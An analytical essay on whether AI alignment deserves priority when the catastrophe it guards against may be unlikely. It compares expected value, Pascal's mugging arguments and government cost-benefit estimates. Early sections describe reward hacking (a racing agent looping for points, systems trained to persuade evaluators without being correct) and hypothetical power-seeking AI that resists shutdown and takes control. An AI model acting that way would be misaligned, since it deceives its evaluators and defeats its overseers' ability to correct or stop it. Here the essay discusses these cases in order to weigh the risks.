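# Prioritising AI alignment when the case rests on unlikely catastrophes

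## The question and the quantities it turns on

AI alignment is work to make AI systems, including very capable ones, reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Many of the people who do this work want to prevent a catastrophe that may well never happen, and any one person's efforts would probably not determine whether it does. Whether they should do this work is a question of cause prioritisation, which compares problems to decide where additional money or work does the most good. A donor who pays for mosquito nets can expect fewer cases of malaria next year, while one who pays for alignment research to lower the chance of a catastrophe may never learn whether the donation made a difference.

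Alignment is hard partly because developers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the system attempts a task and receives a score, and the training process adjusts the system so that it scores higher next time. The score can fail to capture what the developers wanted. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, describes a system that was meant to win a boat-racing video game but was rewarded for in-game points. It steered the boat in circles that kept earning points. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe a case in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones.

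*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* divides the development of trustworthy systems into defining a system's purpose, building the system, and checking that it works as specified. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a profile by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with social impact, describes how researchers train models on human judgements or written principles, have two systems debate so that a person can judge between them, and look inside models for the causes of their behaviour.

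The feared catastrophe is the same kind of failure in a far more capable system. Money, computing power and freedom from being switched off help with almost any goal, so a system with an unintended goal would have reason to acquire them and to resist anyone who might take them away. Bengio and colleagues use the term "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The worst case would be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. 80,000 Hours counts an AI takeover as an existential catastrophe even if humanity survives it, because the systems' goals would determine the future from then on and people could not regain control.

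Experts disagree about how likely these outcomes are. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find them implausible, because they expect that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others find them likely enough to deserve attention, given how bad they would be.

People are dying now of diseases that medicine already understands, and money spent on AI alignment could help treat them instead. A commenter on *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts alignment with cancer research, where several breakthroughs a year measurably reduce the burden of disease. In AI safety, the commenter says, it is harder to make a difference and harder to know whether you have made one. Someone can favour medicine for these reasons without thinking an AI catastrophe impossible, as long as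 they think it unlikely and doubt that research would stop it.

### Expected value and the three factors

The standard way to compare an uncertain benefit with a certain one is by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A 10% chance of saving 1,000 people has an expected value of 100 lives, the same as saving 100 people for sure. 80,000 Hours scores problems this way in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, treating a 10% chance of solving all of a problem as equal to a certain 10% reduction in it. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that a risk-averse person may not value the two equally, but considers the rule a good approximation.

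Some probabilities can be estimated from records. For example, *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, an essay on everyday and existential risks, cites an aviation figure of about one jet engine failure per 400,000 flight hours. We have no comparable record of civilisations that built very capable AI, so the probability of an AI catastrophe is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability where no long-run frequency is available. Two careful people can hold very different credences without either having made an arithmetic mistake.

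With those terms in place, the value of a piece of alignment work is a product of three factors:

value of the work = baseline risk × share of that risk removed × loss in a catastrophe

The baseline risk is the probability that the catastrophe happens without the additional work under discussion, allowing for everything other people will do anyway. Multiplying the first two factors gives the difference made, which is the amount by which a given piece of work, by a person, a field or a government, lowers the probability of catastrophe. By this reckoning, the work deserves priority if the product of all the factors is larger than what the same money and people would achieve elsewhere.

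If the baseline risk is 5% and a research programme removes a fiftieth of it, the risk falls to 4.9%. The difference made is 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000. Percentage points measure absolute changes in probability, so a fall from 10% to 9% is one percentage point. The unit matters because "cuts the risk by 2%" could describe this programme, which removes 2% of the risk, or a fall from 5% to 3%, which is twenty times as large.

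Suppose further that the catastrophe would kill everyone now alive, about 8 billion people, and leave aside all other losses. The programme then saves 8 million lives in expectation. The table shows the effect of reducing each factor tenfold.

| Case | Baseline risk | Share removed | Lives lost in a catastrophe | Difference made | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 5% | 1/50 | 8 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 8 million |
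| Baseline risk ten times lower | 0.5% | 1/50 | 8 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| Share removed ten times lower | 5% | 1/500 | 8 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| Loss ten times lower | 5% | 1/50 | 800 million | 1 in 1,000 | 800,000 |
| All three ten times lower | 0.5% | 1/500 | 800 million | 1 in 100,000 | 8,000 |

Suppose, for illustration, that the same resources spent on health would save 100,000 lives with near certainty. On the starting figures, alignment work would save 80 times as many lives in expectation, and after any single tenfold cut it would still save 8 times as many. After two cuts it would save slightly fewer lives than health spending, and after three it would save far fewer. The advocates' case therefore survives if one of their figures is ten times too high, but fails if all of them are modestly too high.

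The three middle rows have the same expected value but not the same probabilities. In two of them the chance of success has dropped to 1 in 10,000, while in the other it is still 1 in 1,000 and only the prize is smaller. That difference will matter to a person who distrusts long odds as such.

None of this is informative unless the loss is finite. Leben's 2020 essay *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* explores the alternative, in which extinction is an infinite loss and any plausible chance of it outweighs every finite benefit. Dividing the expected loss by ten then changes nothing, because a tenth of infinity is still infinite. Leben also notes that humanity might die out because it lacked advanced AI to protect it. If that is plausible too, he argues, the two infinite losses cancel, and the ordinary benefits of AI are enough to justify building it.

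### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

People who compare causes professionally usually ask about scale (or importance), tractability (or solvability) and neglectedness, rather than starting from this formula. The reference entry *ITN framework* traces the scheme to Holden Karnofsky, who developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a project for finding good uses of charitable money. Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out a quantitative version in late 2014, and 80,000 Hours adopted it. In that version, scale is the good that solving the problem would do, solvability is the fraction of the problem that doubling the effort would solve, and neglectedness depends on how much effort the problem already gets. Multiplying the three in consistent units gives the good done per extra person or dollar.

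For alignment, solving the whole problem means removing the whole baseline risk. Scale is therefore the baseline risk times the loss. The other two headings together produce the share removed. If doubling the field would remove a tenth of the risk, and a programme enlarges the field by a fifth, then the programme removes roughly a fifth of a tenth, which is the fiftieth of the example above. (This treats returns as proportional. 80,000 Hours expects them to diminish, most likely logarithmically, in which case the first fifth does slightly more than its share.)

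Neglectedness depends on how large an addition one more person would be to those already working on a problem. It doesn't require that no one else is working on it, though *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability*, an introduction to the three terms, observes that people often read it that way. 80,000 Hours cites a 2025 analysis that found 1,100 people in organisations that explicitly brand themselves as working on AI safety, and itself estimates that a few thousand people work on major AI risks of all kinds. A field of that size is small enough for one more person to be a noticeable addition, which would not be true of a field of a million.

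The count leaves out people who reduce the risk without aiming to. AI companies want products that do what customers ask, and some of their work on this may also make catastrophe less likely. 80,000 Hours suggests accounting for such indirect effort under solvability, because doubling the deliberate effort solves less of what remains when others are already solving much of the problem for their own reasons. It also warns that a narrowly defined problem tends to look better than a broad one. "Malaria" looks better than "global health" because malaria is an especially promising part of global health, and comparing "alignment" with "global health" unfairly favours alignment in the same way.

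### What "low probability" refers to

The phrase covers an enormous range of probabilities. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* mentions baseline risks of 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, as well as people who put the risk at 1 in 1,000 and conclude that working on it would be falling for Pascal's wager. It places the risks behind many ordinary precautions, such as pilots' training for engine failure, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million. It also mentions a 1 in 10^20 chance of a benefit of 10^40, which has the same expected value as a certain benefit of 10^20, though hardly anyone would treat the two as equal. That chance is 10^17 times smaller than 1 in 1,000, so an argument for dismissing it may not apply to a 1 in 1,000 risk.

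The figures also describe different things. In the worked example, with the field assumed to have 3,000 people, the catastrophe has a probability of 1 in 20. The programme adds 600 people and lowers that probability by 1 in 1,000, so each of them lowers it by about 1 in 600,000 on average. A critic who calls alignment a bet at worse than one in half a million and a researcher who says the risk is 5% could therefore agree on every number in the example.

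80,000 Hours has a conversion table in which one extra person's effect on existential risk ranges from 0.001% down to 0.0000001%. Read as percentage points, that is 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. The organisation equates the lowest figure with saving two lives a year, but it calls these figures extremely approximate and advises using them only for comparisons.

*AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a high baseline risk of catastrophe does not answer the Pascal's mugging worry, because the relevant number is the chance that you make the difference. ("P(doom)" is slang for the baseline risk, and a Pascal's mugging is a case in which a tiny chance of a vast promised payoff seems to oblige you to pay.) One commenter replied that the usual question is what society should do, and that society could plausibly reduce the risk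 a great deal. The author accepted this for a government but not for an individual, for whom the step from "the risk is high" to "I can avert it" is much too doubtful to leave unstated. A high baseline risk can even be a reason to expect less from individual effort, since if the risk is high because alignment is extremely difficult, any given effort probably removes only a small share of it.

The answer depends on who is asking, whether a government, a foundation or a graduate choosing a job, and just as much on whose lives are counted in the loss. Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, quotes a calculation that puts the loss at more than 10^16 lives, nearly all of them future ones. On that figure, lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point (1 in 100 million) is worth at least 100 million lives. If only the 8 billion people alive today are counted,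 the same reduction is worth 80. Thorstad thinks calculations that count future lives in this way overstate the value of reducing risk. One fault he lists in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) is that they ignore the other dangers humanity would still face after surviving this one.

People who agree on every number may still disagree about how to act on them. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000) considers an upper bound on the chance that an experiment might cause a global disaster, and examines whether the expected number of deaths is a reasonable test of safety. It argues that because people are normally averse to risk, an expected toll of one death would still be too high, by a margin that depends on how averse they are. Risk aversion therefore supports more precaution. A rule that treats sufficiently small probabilities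 as zero has the opposite effect, and could dismiss the individual's 1 in 600,000 while still counting the programme's 1 in 1,000.

The estimate of baseline risk rests more on argument than on observation, and Bales and colleagues advise readers to treat the arguments as trying to show that their conclusions are plausible, not that they are proven or very probable. If those arguments are weak, 5% is far too high. The remaining factor, the share of the risk that alignment work removes, may be the hardest to estimate. 80,000 Hours says solvability is typically the most difficult factor to score because it requires a forecast, while the others mostly require measurement. It cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 70% wanted safety research to have higher priority and a majority thought alignment was harder than other problems in AI.

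## Is alignment work a case of Pascal's mugging?

Critics who call alignment work a Pascal's mugging compare it to a story in which a man hands his wallet to a stranger because of a promise he thinks is almost certainly false. The story adapts an argument by the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal but leaves out the part that was easiest to attack.

### From the wager to the mugging

Pascal argued that you should commit yourself to God even if you doubt that God exists. If you do and God exists, you gain an infinite reward, and if God doesn't exist, you have given up only some finite pleasures. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, write this as an expected-value calculation in which committing yourself has infinite expected value and not committing yourself has only finite expected value. As with Leben's infinite loss, the size of the probability makes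 no difference, so a one in a trillion chance that God exists is as compelling as an even chance.

That makes the argument too strong. Hájek and Jackson point out that tossing a coin to decide whether to commit also has infinite expected value, since half of infinity is infinity, and so does committing only if you win a lottery with a million tickets. By Pascal's arithmetic, committing outright is no better than either of these. The argument also has to deal with rival gods. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, mentions a "Professor God" who lets only atheists into heaven, and observes that infinite rewards on opposite sides are easy to cancel against each other.

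But Pascal's wager doesn't need an infinite reward. Hájek and Jackson note that only finitely many people will ever consider the wager, so one of them must have the lowest positive credence in God, and a large enough finite reward will outweigh even that person's doubts. A finite reward also avoids the problem with coins and lottery tickets, because half of it is worth less than the whole.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about risks from AI, named the finite version Pascal's mugging. In his example, a stranger claims that our universe is a simulation and threatens to use magic powers from outside it to create and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless you hand over five dollars. In this notation, 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high. 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

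Yudkowsky was considering probabilities assigned by Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of learning from evidence that gives a hypothesis a lower probability the longer the computer program needed to describe it. The stranger's story is therefore extremely improbable. But an extra arrow adds almost no length, so the threat can grow much faster than its probability shrinks. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by a probability with a Bible's worth of zeros after the decimal point leaves it practically unchanged. Stories that favour refusing the stranger would help only if they cancelled this one exactly. Yudkowsky expected that a person would laugh and walk on, but worried that an AI system built to reason strictly in this way would not. He had no satisfactory solution.

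*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turned the problem into a dialogue with smaller numbers. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he tries to bargain for Pascal's wallet. Pascal thinks there is perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance that the man would bring back ten times the wallet's contents tomorrow. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal still refuses, because he doubts that the man has that much money and so believes the larger promise less.

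The mugger then claims to have magical powers that can produce any finite amount of happiness. He asks Pascal how likely it is that he has these powers and will keep any promise he makes, however generous. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion (10^16). The money in Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day to him, so a promise of 10^16 happy days would be an even trade. The mugger offers a hundred times as many. Pascal can now expect 100 happy days in exchange for one, and because he is committed to maximising expected value, he hands over the wallet.

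Pascal's mistake, if he makes one, is to give a single credence for promises of every size. Until then he had protected himself by trusting bigger promises less. If he had kept cutting his credence tenfold whenever the promise grew tenfold, no offer would have become worth taking. Yudkowsky uses the arrows to argue that this defence is hard to justify in general, because a claim can become vastly bigger without becoming much more complicated.

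### A mugger who has read the literature

The same problem can arise without magic, as in Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*. A descendant of Pascal is drinking in a pub when a stranger tells him that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone. He says the brewery that makes the pub's beer is also developing the only vaccine that could be ready in time, but is £2 short on its electricity bill. If Pascal buys him a pint, he claims, humanity will survive.

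Pascal gives the plague a credence of one in a billion and, supposing that part is true, gives the rest of the story one in a million. Together that makes one in a quadrillion (10^15). The mugger then reminds Pascal of the published work on existential risk he gave him earlier, which suggests that the Earth could stay habitable for another billion years. With a billion people alive at any time, that comes to about ten quadrillion future lives, so the pint saves ten lives in expectation.

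Pascal's best reply is that surviving the plague doesn't secure the whole billion years, because something else may wipe out humanity later, and he puts the chance of that at 99%. The mugger divides by a hundred and gets a tenth of a life, which is still a lot for £2. Thorstad's objection about ignoring later dangers, mentioned above, is similar. It can greatly reduce an estimate, but the estimate stays large if the future is big enough.

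The mugger then points out that the same problem arises in Pascal's everyday choices. Driving to one shop rather than another slightly raises the chance of a collision with a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal answers with an equally silly story about the other shop, whose bright orange packaging might make a future leader irritable, and proposes to treat the two risks as equal. The mugger agrees that both choices carry risks but sees no reason why they should balance exactly. With ten quadrillion lives at stake, even a tiny difference would determine which shop Pascal should choose.

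Balfour's Pascal can escape only by giving up his commitment to maximising expected value, which he refuses to consider. The dialogue is awkward for alignment because its large number comes from the literature people cite when arguing for reducing existential risk. Anyone whose whole case is that the future is so valuable that any chance of saving it is worth pursuing ought to buy the pint too. Advocates therefore need the chance to be more than tiny, and most of them say it is.

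### The defence that the risk is high

Ozy Brennan, in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, gives the usual defence, which is that people who work in AI safety don't think the risk is tiny. For an article, Brennan asked some of them how likely human extinction is in the next decade. They gave answers such as 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%. None of them said the chance was one in a sextillion but the future was valuable enough to make up for it. Brennan thinks some people have argued that way about the far future, and calls them silly, along with those who use their argument to dismiss all work on existential risk.

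People deal with 10% chances every day. If the library gives out free ice cream one day a week and you've forgotten which, it's reasonable to drop in and see. Brennan's own estimate is much lower than the researchers', perhaps 1%, but that is also a familiar probability, roughly the share of people with red hair. According to Brennan, people reason tolerably well about chances of 1 in 100 and even 1 in 10,000, but badly about 1 in a billion.

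The interviews are weak evidence of how high the risk is, because people who expect catastrophe are more likely to take jobs preventing it, as Brennan acknowledges, and colleagues who say 99% can make 50% sound moderate. But whether this is Pascal's mugging depends on what the interviewees believe. Someone who works on a problem because they think it has a 10% chance of killing everyone may be wrong about the risk, but they aren't making the mistake that the mugger exploits.

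In *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, Yudkowsky complained about people who hear of an enormous payoff, are reminded of Pascal's wager, and conclude that the probability must be tiny. A large payoff is no evidence of a tiny probability, because how likely a scenario is depends on the reasons for believing it. Extinction, for example, would be just as bad whether its chance were 50% or one in a quadrillion.

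Brennan's percentages are baseline risks, however, so they are open to the objection described earlier from Elliott Thornley's *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (April 2026). Thornley illustrates it with a story in which God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley says he can make the coin land heads if you give him your wallet. You put the chance that he is telling the truth at "1 in a bajillion", and he reminds you that the result will affect ten bajillion people. When you say that this sounds like a mugging, he objects that the chance of hell is 50%, which is not small.

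Paying him would still be absurd. The baseline risk is one half, but handing over your wallet would remove almost none of it. The story doesn't depend on God. When a commenter wondered whether the setting mattered, Thornley agreed that an asteroid with an even chance of hitting the Earth would work as well. One of Brennan's readers, who works in AI safety, makes the same point about careers, saying that the risk may be substantial while a typical person's influence on it is extremely small.

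Brennan's defence still holds for regulation, which much of the essay discusses, because a government can plausibly remove a noticeable share of even a 1% risk.

Thornley thinks an individual's chance of making a difference is high enough. He says the outcome is still undecided, and his readers are at most about four steps removed from presidents and the heads of AI companies, so they can influence someone who influences someone who matters. That is a reason to think the chance is better than one in a bajillion, but it doesn't give us a usable estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that influence has to pass through four people and has a 1 in 100 chance of surviving each step. The chance that it gets through all four is then 1 in 100 million, and it might still not change the outcome.

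A commenter pointed out that AI safety work has a small chance of causing a catastrophe as well as a small chance of averting one, whereas the mugger either fixes the coin or does nothing. Thornley accepted that both chances count. Many people in the field believe that some respected projects make things worse, though they disagree about which ones.

That suggests a different test for muggings, proposed by one reader of *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*. The test is whether the reasoning supports the opposite action equally well. The argument for paying Bostrom's mugger fails, because there might just as easily be an unseen anti-mugger who rewards people for keeping their wallets. The reader thinks the case for AI safety work would fail too if human-level AI had only a one in a trillion chance of arriving within 200 years. Research done so far in advance could set the field on a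 bad course as easily as a good one, so nobody would know what to do about the risk.

I would not rely heavily on this test. The mugger in the pub can reply that two opposing chances are rarely exactly equal. The test is useful mainly for exposing cases where the speaker has picked one story out of many for no reason. Alignment researchers who study faults in existing systems have a reason to work on those faults, even if some of their work backfires.

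### Risks of one in a million

Suppose the difference one person makes is small but not absurdly small. Gregory Lewis argues in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* that people already take chances of this size seriously without being thought foolish. He proposes a conservative threshold of one in a million, at or above which he says worries about Pascal's mugging are out of place.

Lewis's best-known example is flying. At the rate of engine failure quoted earlier, the chance of an engine failing on a typical flight is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. Airliners have more than one engine, and pilots rehearse failures in simulators and plan for one before each take-off. Lewis estimates that, with these precautions, an engine failure causes a fatal crash on at most one in a million flights. A pilot who skipped the training would very probably come to no harm, yet we admire pilots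 who take it seriously.

Voting is a second comparison. A common estimate of the chance that one vote decides an election is between 1/N and 10/N, where N is the number of voters, depending on how close the race is. With 10 million voters, that is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million. The expected benefit of voting for the better party might be only cents to the voter personally, but if that party's victory benefits the whole electorate, the expected benefit to everyone together can be thousands of dollars.

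Lewis also cites asteroid defence. The chance of a "planet killer" asteroid hitting Earth is roughly 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million per century. Astronomers have been looking for such objects for decades, and space agencies have tested ways of deflecting them. Few people regard this work as a case of Pascal's mugging.

Thornley's distinction matters here too, because Lewis's figures do not all measure the same thing. The table lists them alongside the muggers' offers and the earlier example, in which 600 extra alignment workers lower the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 1,000.

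| Case | Probability | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| An engine fails on a typical flight | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Baseline risk |
| One alignment worker averts a catastrophe | 1 in 600,000 | Difference made |
| One vote decides an election with 10 million voters | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million | Difference made |
| A planet-killing asteroid hits in a given century | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million | Baseline risk |
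| The pint saves humanity (Balfour) | 1 in 10^15 | Difference made |
| The mugger keeps his promise (Bostrom) | 1 in 10^16 | Difference made |

One astronomer removes only part of the asteroid risk, so an astronomer's own contribution must be smaller than the asteroid figure. The same is true of the pilot and the engine figure. Voting is therefore the closest parallel to alignment work. The alignment worker's chance is slightly better than the voter's and more than a billion times better than the pint's. These comparisons depend on made-up inputs. If the baseline risk were ten times lower, the worker's chance would fall to 1 in 6 million, which is below Lewis's line but still in the range of a vote.

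### A whole career, on a probability nobody has measured

Voting takes an hour or so, while a forty-year full-time career in alignment takes about 80,000 hours that could go to other work. A commenter on Thornley's essay asked how high the chance would have to be to justify a career, as opposed to an easy precaution like wearing a seatbelt.

A reader of Lewis's essay argues that wearing seatbelts is not a bet on tiny odds when the odds are added up over a lifetime. The lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1%, and always wearing a seatbelt removes a decent part of it. Looking both ways at every road lowers the lifetime chance of injury by at least about 1 in 1,000. So a person could ignore anything that adds up to less than 1 in 1,000 over their life and still do both. The alignment worker's 1 in 600,000 is already a lifetime figure, so it is 600 times too small to meet this standard.

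The pilot example has a similar weakness. Pilots fly passengers to their destinations, and emergency drills are a small part of the job. Airlines also have selfish reasons to prevent crashes, which bring lawsuits and frighten customers. So unlike an alignment researcher whose goal is to prevent extinction, a pilot doesn't have to value a one in a million chance to find the career worthwhile.

I think this objection shows that Lewis's examples prove less than they seem to, but it doesn't show that the career is a mugging. A lifetime limit of 1 in 1,000 would also rule out voting for the sake of the result, and the reader who suggests the limit accepts that. It ignores the size of the payoff too, since the seatbelt protects one person and the alignment worker might protect billions. And cost is something that expected value already takes into account. If a career costs 80,000 times as much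 as a vote, it has to do 80,000 times as much good in expectation. That is a demanding standard, but meeting it doesn't require any special rule for small chances. (Adding up risks over a lifetime, or slicing them into single trips, raises a problem for every such rule, discussed later.)

Yudkowsky is stricter than Lewis about careers. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, he says people who build their lives on a 1 in 10,000 shot at something enormous will almost always fail. He makes an exception for people who have underestimated the chance, and cites the physicist Leo Szilard, who was trying to get Enrico Fermi to take nuclear chain reactions seriously. At those odds, the prediction of failure is hard to dispute for any one person. But it is a reason to choose another career only for someone who wants to make a difference personally, rather than to raise the chance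 that somebody does.

Alignment also lacks the records that make people comfortable with the other cases. Engineers have investigated many crashes, and elections happen often enough to build statistical models. As one commenter on Lewis's essay points out, humanity can't go through thousands of catastrophes to learn how to prevent them. Another commenter thinks this lack of data is why the argument feels like a mugging. His estimate of what a year of AI safety work would achieve might multiply five quantities, each uncertain by a factor of ten. If all five were too optimistic by that much, the result would be 100,000 times too high, and 1 in 600,000 would become 1 in 60 billion. Independent errors would partly cancel, but the typical combined error would still be a factor of about 170.

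The philosopher Richard Chappell, also replying to Lewis, would define Pascalian probabilities by their lack of support rather than their size. If good astronomical models gave a tracking programme a one in a trillion chance of preventing extinction, he would take the figure at face value. He distrusts numbers that people have more or less made up, because they could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

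Lewis agrees that weak support matters but would rather lower the number than discard it. He thinks that someone who finds the argument for AI risk outlandish should cut the estimate, by orders of magnitude if necessary, and then treat the result like any other probability. This seems right to me. If you think there is an even chance that the 1 in 600,000 is correct, and that otherwise alignment work achieves nothing, your credence should be 1 in 1.2 million. That halves the value of the work, and you shouldn't discount it again for the same doubts. But it is hard to decide how large the cut should be, especially for people who haven't studied the subject.

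Outsiders may be unable to follow the technical arguments, and they know that a con artist would also make claims nobody can check. Successful prevention would not reassure them much either, because they would see only that no disaster happened. Bram Cohen, in *pascals mugging and ai safety*, suggests telling a mugger who claims to be an alien that you would gladly help a real one, but that if you pay impostors you'll have nothing left when a real one arrives, so you need some evidence first. It is fair to ask the same of anyone raising money to prevent a catastrophe. Unlike the mugger, alignment researchers can point to experiments and to arguments that other people can examine, and the strength of their case depends on how well those hold up.

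### What a low chance does to the case

People disagree about when a probability is too small to act on. Lewis regards 1 in 100 as clearly acceptable and 1 in 10 billion as reasonably Pascalian, and sets his threshold at 1 in a million to be cautious. The worked example's 1 in 600,000 is above that threshold, but below Yudkowsky's 1 in 10,000 for life plans and the lifetime limit of 1 in 1,000. A government that could lower the risk by a percentage point would meet all three thresholds. So someone can reasonably consider an individual's career in alignment a case of Pascal's mugging and still want the government to fund alignment research.

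The Pascal's mugging objection does defeat the argument that the future is so large that the probability hardly matters, because the same reasoning would justify paying the mugger. The objection has much less force against someone who claims a modest chance of preventing a great loss and is willing to defend that estimate.

Suppose an enthusiast believes that a career in alignment has a 1 in 60,000 chance of saving the 8 billion people now alive, which is worth about 133,000 lives in expectation. A critic persuades her that the true figure is 1 in 600,000, which lowers the expected value to about 13,000 lives. If she could save 20,000 lives by running vaccination programmes instead, she should now do that. The critic has shown that alignment does less good than vaccination, without needing to call it a mugging. If she could save only 5,000 lives through vaccination, the critic's correction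 would be just as accurate, but alignment would still save more lives in expectation.

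## The case that counts only people alive today

Someone who thinks we owe little to people who don't exist yet can still prioritise preventing an AI catastrophe, because it would kill people alive today. In his 2022 essay *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*, Neel Nanda argued that it is enough to accept that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime. ("EA" is effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, and "x-risk" is existential risk.) Nanda works full-time on AI safety and had recently joined the AI company Anthropic when he wrote the essay. He is sceptical of some moral theories that effective altruists often rely on, and he cares more about people alive now than about those in the distant future, but he thinks this makes almost no difference to what he should do.

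A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Nanda's own estimate is 10–20%, but he argues from 1% because a newcomer might reject any further claim he adds. He concedes that people can reasonably reject one more premise of the argument, that we should put large resources into averting extremely bad outcomes even though the effort may turn out to have been unnecessary. In its defence, he notes that most people want bridges and planes to have far less than a 0.1% chance of failure, whether or not they believe in maximising expected value.

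That is a good reason to take a 1% risk seriously. But engineers know how to make a bridge safer and roughly what it will cost. We can't work out how to reduce a 1% chance of extinction, or what that would cost, from the probability alone.

### What Americans would pay for a small cut in risk

Governments regularly buy protection that most people will never need, and economists have a standard way of valuing it. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. Researchers estimate it by asking people what they would pay for small reductions in risk, or from what people spend on helmets and smoke alarms and how much extra employers pay for dangerous work.

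Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this method to catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people. (Thornley also wrote the story about God's coin in the previous section.) They propose that the US government fund a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They project that it would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and expect it to lower the probability of such a catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They then work out what that is worth:

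1. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people, so if a catastrophe happens, each American has at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in it. The package therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, or 1 in 1,800.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for a statistical life in 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. At $7 million each, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
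4. Economists count later benefits for less. If the government pays the whole cost at the start, gets the benefit only after ten years, and discounts it by 7% a year, the value falls to $646 billion.

The package costs about $1,200 per American and provides each with a risk reduction worth about $1,960. Shulman and Thornley estimate that Americans already alive would get about 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, which is still more than the total cost. They prefer this argument partly because they think one about future generations would require more sacrifice than voters would accept.

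Most of these inputs are deliberately unfavourable to the package. They also leave out everyone in other countries and any smaller catastrophe the package might prevent. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of what the package would achieve. With that figure, the Department's $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

But the calculation depends on the 0.1-point reduction in risk, which they judge plausible but do not derive. They illustrate it by describing an enormous set of possible worlds that fit our evidence about this one, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the total risk from the three sources at about 1.85% per decade, so the package would have to remove about a twentieth of it. On their unfavourable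 inputs, the package breaks even if it reduces the risk by 0.062 points. With the higher value of life and lower discount rate, it breaks even at 0.025. The conclusion therefore holds if the 0.1 figure is a moderate overestimate, but not if it is ten times too high.

Most of the package is also for defence against disease. Biological defences account for about $300 billion of the $320 billion that Shulman and Thornley itemise, and research on AI safety and governance for at most $10 billion. They argue that the biological measures would be worth buying just to prevent pandemics like Covid-19, which happen about once a century. A sceptic about AI risk could accept the calculation on those grounds and still reject the AI spending.

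The AI item can be tested separately. By the same arithmetic, $10 billion is well spent if it lowers the risk of catastrophe over the decade by 1 in 65,000. Ord's figure for AI is 10% over a century, or about 1% per decade, so the money would need to remove only about 1/700 of the AI risk. If the AI risk were a hundred times lower, the money would need to remove about a seventh of it. On the estimates of most people who take the risk at all seriously, the spending passes this test easily.

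### Jones's model of national spending

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones considers spending by the whole country. He begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in lost activity in the face of a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. But if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

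In his model, people divide their income between consumption and safety measures for ten years, and then face a single risk of extinction. Spending on safety makes them poorer now but more likely to be alive afterwards. They have found the best balance when one more dollar would do as much good spent on safety as spent on consumption. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, this condition becomes:

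s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is what a person's remaining years are worth, measured in years of consumption. Dividing a value of $10 million by average annual consumption of $56,000 gives about 180. Jones first tries an effectiveness of 0.01, which he considers low, and a risk of 1%. Multiplying both by 180 gives 0.018, so nearly 1.8% of income should go to safety.

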